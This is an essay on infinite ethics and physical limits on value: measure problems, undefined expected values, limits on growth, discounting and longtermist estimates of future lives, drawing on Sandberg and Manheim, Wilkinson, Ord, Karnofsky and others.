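There may be no unique way to average value over infinitely many people. Suppose an act helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others by the same amount. If we list them alternately, one helped and one harmed, the average effect is zero. If we list two helped people for each harmed one, the list still includes everybody, but the average effect is a gain of one third of that amount. In a uniform universe we could settle the order by counting outwards from some point in space. Cosmologists have no agreed method for the multiverses that some theories of the early universe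 predict, and they call this the measure problem. Saving one life among infinitely many people also doesn't change the average, so someone without copies who renormalises in this way again faces Bostrom's paralysis.

Shulman had two further routes to infinity, and neither needs an unusual decision theory. One starts from the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes give birth to new universes, which produce black holes and universes of their own. If so, each black hole could start an endless line of universes, and anyone who could change the number of black holes could change the number of these lines. Manheim agreed that the paper should perhaps have covered this, but argued that we would have no control over what the new universes contained and that our only infinite effect would be on how many black holes there were. Shulman replied that this was the infinite effect he had in mind.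 Manheim's point does limit the usefulness of that power, which would help only if the average new universe was worth having.

The remaining possibility is that we live in a computer simulation. Our physics would then describe the simulation, and the world outside might have no such limits. Shulman thought simulations would be especially common in worlds where computation is abundant. Another forum user objected that the main argument for taking simulations seriously assumes that our physics is roughly true of the world outside, because otherwise we have no basis for guessing what the people there would simulate. Shulman accepted that this weakened the case somewhat, but noted that physicists already model worlds with laws unlike our own.

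Manheim said that infinite value would require both that we are in a simulation and that we can influence the world outside it in ways we can determine. A commenter pointed out that people rarely have that kind of assurance about anything, and that rough probabilities about the simulators would be enough. Manheim agreed, and concluded that all expected value would then depend on this one possibility. He took this as a reason for suspicion, as he did with the chance that physics is wrong, though he had no argument that the probability was zero.

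### Brains that appear after heat death

After heat death, random fluctuations might produce thinking brains, which physicists call Boltzmann brains. Over infinite time there could be infinitely many. Manheim and Sandberg say that we can't affect their states, or how those states are distributed, so the brains are irrelevant to decisions even if their experiences matter morally.

A commenter objected that Manheim was confusing what we can't predict with what we can't influence, since a hurricane still matters even if a butterfly can't foresee it. Manheim replied that what happens now might affect the exact course of events after heat death, but not the range of possible outcomes or their probabilities.

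Tarsney and Wilkinson's version of this reply concedes more to the objection. They accept that our acts may alter which brains appear and when, since slight changes in gravity or electric fields can alter fluctuations. But they argue that we have no evidence that any particular brain is more likely to appear under one act than another. Each possible brain therefore has the same probability whatever we do, and cancels out when we compare our options.

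Sandberg and Manheim mention an exception. If someone could destroy space-time, for example by triggering a collapse of the vacuum to a lower energy state, no more brains would appear. Whether that was good would depend on whether those brains' lives would have been good or bad on the whole. A single decision would then have an infinite effect. This would require a vacuum that can collapse and a way to trigger the collapse, but no new family of universes.

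### Carlsmith and Manheim on real decisions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long essay on infinite ethics about a year after the paper came out. Manheim commented that it continued a trend of wasting time on a subject with little bearing on real decisions, and he was frustrated that it didn't address his and Sandberg's arguments.

Carlsmith replied that he had already accepted that our causal influence is probably finite. He thought infinities still mattered in practice, because physics might be wrong and because we might have infinite acausal influence. He also thought they mattered in theory, because an ethical theory should cover physically impossible cases, and people have clear judgements about some of them, such as that creating an infinite heaven is better than creating an infinite hell.

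Manheim replied, in part, that there are far more possible philosophies than anyone has time to examine before acting, and that some get attention because they are fascinating, whether or not they are plausible. He therefore wanted more than a non-zero probability before taking one seriously. He also distrusted intuitions about such remote cases, and compared them to a mistake in machine learning. A program that has seen only small, black, furry cats may learn that small, black, furry things are cats, and then misclassify a large grey cat and a small black dog. Similarly, he argued, people form moral rules in everyday situations and then apply them to cases where there is no reason to trust those rules.

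The point about time is a good reason for most people not to work on infinite ethics, but it doesn't address Carlsmith's practical claim that expected value theory already gives absurd results for ordinary choices if small chances of infinite value are included. The warning about intuitions is a stronger objection to elaborate theories than to the judgement that heaven is better than hell, which hardly depends on stretching a rule beyond its usual cases.

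### When every outcome is finite

Expected value can be infinite even if every possible outcome is finite. The commenter with the 0.1 per cent estimate mentioned this as a separate problem for the paper and credited the point to Michael Dickens, another writer on the subject.

Suppose we are certain that value has an upper limit $V$, some whole number, but don't know what it is. Suppose also that the chance of its being at least $N$ is $1/N$. The expected value of the limit is then

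$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty} P(V \ge N) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \cdots$$

The first million terms add up to about 14, and the first $10^{100}$ terms to about 231, but the sum grows without bound. If the chance fell as $1/N^2$, the sum would be about 1.64. A finite expectation therefore requires very high limits to be improbable enough, and knowing that some limit exists doesn't guarantee that.

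This is awkward for the broadest version of Manheim and Sandberg's argument, in which value could be as large as the number of possible physical states ($2^B$ for a region that stores $B$ bits). Expected value is then finite only if the probability that the accessible universe can store more than $B$ bits falls faster than $2^{-B}$. The paper's figure for the reachable universe is about $10^{122}$ bits. The true figure would have to be roughly $2^{10^{122}}$ times less likely to exceed twice that number than to exceed the number itself, and no measurement in cosmology justifies that much confidence. The problem is milder if value grows only in proportion to the number of people, $N$, but the probability of more than $N$ people still has to fall faster than $1/N$.

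The length of the future raises the same issue. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that the expected duration can be infinite even if the future is sure to end, as long as we don't know how low the yearly risk of ending is. Suppose the risk is constant and equally likely to be anything between zero and 1 per cent. A yearly risk of $h$ gives an expected duration of $1/h$ years. If we average over the risks above some minimum, each tenfold reduction in that minimum adds about 230 years to the expected duration. The minimum can be reduced tenfold any number of times, so the expected duration over the whole range is infinite.

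If everything were certain to end within $10^{36}$ years, the expected duration in the same example would be only about 7,900 years. So a physical limit is very useful to someone who is certain of it, but even a small chance that there is no limit makes the expectation infinite again.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the real future may be undefined, which is worse than infinite. He sets infinite outcomes aside and starts with a known puzzle, the Pasadena game. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

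$$1 - \frac12 + \frac13 - \frac14 + \cdots$$

The sum of the terms approaches about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can make it approach any number. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

His model of the far future has the same defect. Life spreads into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one in a given period as to die out, and life in them may turn out to be good or bad on the whole. The total value then behaves like a gamble he names the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a value $v$ is

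$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|\sqrt{|v|}}$$

for positive constants $a$ and $b$. In this game the chance of a value above $N$ falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, more slowly than $1/N$. The good side alone would have infinite expected value and the bad side alone would have minus infinity, and their sum is undefined. Mixing in other models doesn't help, because any non-zero probability of the Aquila game makes the whole prospect undefined. Expected value theory then can't say that any option is better than another. It can't even say that two breakfast cereals are equally good when they have identical effects on the future.

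If Sandberg and Manheim are right about physics, the clusters couldn't go on multiplying, because they would share a finite stock of matter and energy. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may well be impossible, but replies that we don't know it is, and that a small probability of it is enough for his argument. So they disagree, as before, about whether to include a remote possibility in the calculation.

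Counting only the difference an act makes would help with some of his cases. By that measure, the cereals are equally good, and saving a child is good if the far future has the same prospects either way. But this approach fails for an act that lowers the risk of extinction, because the difference such an act makes is an extra chance of the Aquila game.

Wilkinson thinks expected value theory can survive with a suitable extension. He concentrates on one that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off equal slices of probability at the two ends, and takes the expected value of what remains as the slices shrink towards nothing. The symmetrical Aquila game then has a value of zero, as one would expect. But if the far future is even slightly more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance that it happens, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now.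 The extension also violates independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which is better. The other remedy he considers is to value extreme outcomes less than proportionally, which is close to the low upper bound on utility that Beckstead and Thomas call timid.

### Theories that can handle infinities

Tarsney and Wilkinson offer a way to avoid Bostrom's paralysis without disregarding distant places. They compare two worlds person by person, or place by place, and add up the differences. Suppose that in one world the first person has a value of 0 and everyone else has 1. In another, the first person has 1, the next two have 0, and everyone after them has 1. Both totals are infinite. Subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros forever. These differences add up to 1, so the first world is better.

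A similar rule covers uncertainty. For each place, we multiply each possible amount of value by the difference in its probability between the two options, then add up the results across all places. Places with the same prospects under both options contribute nothing. Almost every existing theory of infinite value agrees with these rules. The rules support Sandberg and Manheim's claim that a finite difference is enough for a decision, while counting the inaccessible parts of the universe as fully as our own.

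The rules can also handle some infinite effects. If an act raises the chance that an infinite happy population will exist from 50 to 51 per cent, every possible member gains a little, and the act is better. But when an act improves the prospects of infinitely many people and worsens those of infinitely many others, the sum can depend on the order of addition, and the rules then give no answer. Tarsney and Wilkinson think we plausibly face such cases. Helping humanity survive might slightly raise the chance that our descendants create new universes or run infinite computations, for better or worse. The hardest cases are therefore the ones longtermists care about most. Other theorists have proved that every theory of infinite value must violate some principle that seems obvious for finite populations.

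Standard mathematics gives $1+1+1+\cdots$ and $2+2+2+\cdots$ the same value, infinity. Ord instead uses the hyperreals, a number system with many infinite numbers of different sizes, and gives the first sum the value $\omega$ and the second $2\omega$. If one person in the first world gains one unit, the total becomes $\omega + 1$, which is larger. His method can therefore reflect both the infinite difference between the two worlds and the effect of a single good deed, which an average would miss.

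The order of addition still matters. The St Petersburg gamble is worth about $\log_2 \omega$ if we count payoff by payoff, but $\omega$ if we count coin toss by coin toss. Some sums also depend on an arbitrary choice in how mathematicians construct the hyperreals. Adding up value across infinite space requires choosing a starting point and working outwards, although nothing in physics makes one point the right place to start. Ord says the method needs substantial further development before it could apply to a realistic universe.

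It also leaves the problem of small probabilities unsolved. On Ord's scale, a 0.1 per cent chance of $\omega$ is worth $0.001\omega$, which is still more than any finite number.

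## What a finite limit means for growth and the long-term future

The highest limit in Sandberg and Manheim's argument, the number of possible physical states, is too high to constrain anyone's plans. At 2 per cent growth a year, value doubles every 35 years, so doubling once for every bit the Milky Way could store would take about $10^{108}$ years. Ordinary matter will probably have decayed long before then. But Sandberg and Manheim also propose a separate, much lower limit on economic growth, which would end growth at today's rate within thousands of years.

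### Two per cent for 100,000 years

World output is about 100 trillion dollars a year. If it grew by 2 per cent a year in real terms, it would be $10^{860}$ times as large in 100,000 years. Nothing that leaves Earth could get much beyond the Milky Way in that time. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and light takes about 60,000 years to get from here to the far side. Andromeda, the nearest other large galaxy, is more than two million light-years away.

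Sandberg and Manheim therefore ask how much a whole galaxy could be worth. As a starting value they take everything humanity could invest today, which they estimate by treating world output as a permanent income and discounting it at 2 per cent. They then imagine increasingly extravagant uses for the galaxy's mass of $3\times10^{42}$ kilograms, enough for $4\times10^{40}$ people, and work out the average growth rate that each use implies:

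$$\text{rate} = \frac{\ln(\text{final value}/\text{starting value})}{\text{years}}$$

| What the galaxy becomes | Final value (dollars) | Growth factor | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239, at about 5 dollars a milligram | $1.5\times10^{49}$ | $3\times10^{32}$ | 0.075% |
| People who each produce 1 million dollars a year | $4\times10^{51}$ | $8\times10^{34}$ | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's world output every year | $4\times10^{59}$ | $8\times10^{42}$ | 0.1% |
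| People who each produce $10^{100}$ dollars a year | $4\times10^{145}$ | $8\times10^{128}$ | 0.3% |

If settlement took only 60,000 years, the last rate would be about 0.5 per cent.

The paper's starting value of $50 quadrillion is ten times too high, because an income of $100 trillion a year, discounted at 2 per cent, is worth $5 quadrillion. Correcting this error multiplies every growth factor by ten but raises the growth rates by only about 0.002 percentage points, because the rate depends on the logarithm of the factor. For the same reason, the growth rate in the second scenario is hardly any higher than in the first, even though the second is worth over 250 times as much.

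Most of the assumptions overstate how much growth is possible. They include people filling the galaxy at once, needing no food or air, and consisting partly of dark matter, since only 6.5 per cent of the mass is ordinary matter. Plutonium is also valued at today's price, though a galaxy full of it would sell for less.

Over longer periods the speed of light matters more. The region within reach can expand no faster than light, so the matter in it grows at most with the cube of time. After $t$ years, cubic growth has a yearly rate of about $3/t$, which is 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand. Eventually the event horizon stops this growth too.

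Sandberg and Manheim consider Robin Hanson's "ems", human minds running on computers, which would need less room than people and could live faster. If each em also made things that all the others enjoy, value could grow with the square of their number, and so with the sixth power of time. Exponential growth would eventually exceed even that. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that long-run growth can be at most polynomial, or no faster than some fixed power of time.

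### How much can an atom be worth?

Economists can reply that growth is an increase in value, not in the amount of material used. Email, for example, replaced most letters and uses far less material. Sandberg and Manheim agree that people can keep arranging the same matter in better ways, and they distinguish their limit from the ecological ones that environmentalists usually discuss. But the amount of matter people can reach, which grows at most with the cube of time, limits value only if the value each kilogram can provide is also limited.

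Their appendix makes this less clear. If value could be as large as the number of possible states, it could grow exponentially until space, energy or time ran out. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years would multiply value by about $10^{860}$, a number that takes fewer than 3,000 bits to write down. The galaxy's storage capacity therefore doesn't rule out such growth, although being able to write down a number that large doesn't make anything worth that much.

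Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), calculated that if the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be $3\times10^{70}$ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, so each would have to support several economies the size of today's. After 100,000 years, each would have to support about $10^{790}$ of them.

Some readers answered that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without more material. Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, tests this with very generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A "perfect year" of such seconds would be worth about $3\times10^8$ times world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be about $3\times10^{78}$ times today's output,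 and 2 per cent growth would reach that in 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those people to have a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

Karnofsky doesn't claim to have proved this impossible. People might discover an experience they value at $10^{71}$ times world output. But a risk-neutral person who valued it that much would accept almost certain death for a one in $10^{71}$ chance of having it. He also thinks a civilisation that understood value well enough to create such experiences would probably get close to the limit quickly, instead of improving by 2 per cent a year for millennia.

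*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on longtermist priorities, argues that if value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then a given amount of matter can produce only so much value, because it can do only so much computing. This supports a ceiling on value but doesn't establish how high it is, so the rates in the table depend on guesses about how much one person could produce, including the very large guess of $10^{100}$ dollars a year. Physics alone doesn't exclude 2 per cent growth for 100,000 years, though such growth is hard to believe.

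### Discounting and the hinge of history

Sandberg and Manheim think the growth limit supports very low discount rates for the distant future. People commonly discount future benefits partly because money can grow in the meantime. At 2 per cent annual growth, 14 cents invested today would pay for a one-dollar benefit in a century, so the benefit is worth 14 cents now. Over 100,000 years, the same reasoning requires an investment that grows $10^{860}$-fold. They admit that this matters only over periods longer than most longtermist policy considers.

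A low rate can still add up to a very large discount. At 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit 100,000 years away counts for about $10^{43}$ times less than the same benefit today. The conclusion favours future people more if growth is fast at first and then stops, because this reason for discounting ends when growth does. A benefit in the year 100,000 would then count for as much as one in the year 50,000.

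People also discount because a future benefit may never arrive, and the growth limit has little bearing on that. But Sandberg and Manheim think the limit makes low discount rates more plausible, which strengthens an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that applies over much shorter periods. Weitzman argued that when the right rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates in the long run. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, a benefit 500 years away is worth almost nothing today at 5 per cent, so nearly all of its average present value comes from the 1 per cent case. That average corresponds to a single rate of about 1.1 per cent.

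Manheim and Sandberg also infer that there may be a "hinge of history", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for a period in which humanity's choices matter unusually much. If exponential growth has to give way to polynomial growth, there must be a transition, and what people do before it might set the course of civilisation. They don't claim that the transition is near, and they admit that the end of fast growth needn't make anything irreversible. People could still change course afterwards, perhaps after a "long reflection" in which humanity works out its values before making permanent choices.

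That concession leaves little of the argument. Karnofsky estimates that growth at today's rate can last only about 82 more centuries, so ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing ever. But a century can grow unusually fast without being unusually influential. It is a hinge of history only if choices made in it can become permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several ways this could happen, including a lasting world government and a handover of control to artificial general intelligence, none of which depends on a limit to growth.

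### Singularities and fast growth from AI

In some models of economic growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date because knowledge helps produce more knowledge, and the feedback is strong enough to keep raising the growth rate. According to Karnofsky, an extrapolation of past growth by David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky takes that to mean the fastest growth possible until physical limits intervene. Under Sandberg and Manheim's limit, too, output can't become infinite, and growth must eventually become polynomial. They also suggested that a singularity might be unlikely soon, but they based this on a 2015 economic study, not on physics.

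Manheim and Sandberg write very little about AI. Apart from the ems and the passage on singularities, they mention only a misaligned AI that fills its memory with the largest number it can store, as an example of something few people would call valuable.

Their limit allows very fast growth for a time. In the third scenario, where each person produces as much as the whole world does today, value grows by a factor of $8\times10^{42}$. At 2 per cent a year that takes about 5,000 years, and at 30 per cent about 380, before allowing for travel time. In 380 years, light from Earth reaches only stars within 380 light-years, a region with less than a millionth of the galaxy's mass. But at 30 per cent a year the economy grows a millionfold in 53 years, so even a limit ten million times lower would allow about 300 years of growth.

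Karnofsky considers still faster growth, driven by advanced AI or digital copies of people. He calculates that the economy would reach his limit of one present-day world economy per atom within about 250 years if it doubled every year, or within 20 if it doubled every month. An average growth rate of 0.1 per cent over 100,000 years therefore gives no reason to doubt forecasts of an AI boom this century.

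### How many lives are at stake

Longtermists usually measure the future in lives, not dollars, and their estimates are already finite. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts with the roughly $10^{13}$ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each star could support $10^{10}$ people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$. Each century of delay in settling it loses that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

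The laws of physics would easily allow this many people. At 70 kilograms each, their total mass would be only slightly greater than the Earth's. Bostrom gets a much larger figure, $10^{38}$ lives a century, by assuming that computers could run human minds, but his argument doesn't need that assumption.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. This comparison works because the total is finite, and Bostrom set aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people. Sandberg and Manheim make the related point that moral progress can approach a finite maximum, whereas any finite achievement would be exactly zero per cent of an infinite one.

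Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, need far fewer people. Their most restricted estimate is $10^{14}$ future lives, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with ten billion lives per century. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

$$10^{14} \times 10^{-8} = 10^6$$

lives. On their main estimate of $10^{24}$ lives, the same reduction is worth $10^{16}$. A finite limit on value changes neither result. The doubtful part of the calculation is how much anyone can lower the risk. For AI safety, where Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence, they estimate that $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives even on the restricted estimate. The same sum spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025.

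A finite universe might still affect what longtermists should do. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, applied the moral parliament to uncertainty about how much computation the universe allows. Suppose the delegates, who each represent a moral theory, bargain before they find out. Total utilitarians care most about universes with room for the most lives, so they would trade away their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. If our universe turns out to be small, they should leave decisions to the other delegates. Dai later wrote, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that total utilitarians might not accept this, and they could object that nobody ever made the bargain. Even if they do accept it, total utilitarianism would have less say over the lives at stake, but the number of those lives would be the same.

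### If value levels off

A physical limit caps resources, but each additional galaxy can still be worth as much as the last. The stakes can shrink if value levels off as resources grow. Assuming that it does is also one way to avoid Pascal's mugging.

MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed this view in the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. Mogensen doubted that levelling off mattered much in itself, since value could level off many orders of magnitude above where it is today. MacAskill agreed this was possible in principle. But he thought that people believe in an upper bound because of common-sense intuitions, and that those intuitions imply a bound so low that a very good society confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to it.

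*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a society of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. Most people would not give it up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If they are right to refuse, and extinction counts as zero, no future is more than a thousand times as good as this society.

The difference from a physical limit is enormous. If value is proportional to resources, filling the roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach with societies like ours would be about $10^{22}$ times as good as having one. If MacAskill is right about where common sense puts the bound, filling them would be less than twice as good. If value levelled off at the equivalent of $10^{12}$ lives, the tiny reduction in extinction risk in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation would be worth at most 10,000 lives, not $10^{16}$.

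*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that even if the value of good futures levels off, the badness of suffering doesn't seem to, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If good outcomes have a low upper bound and bad ones are limited only by physics, the worst possible future is more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best is good. A one-in-$10^{22}$ chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.
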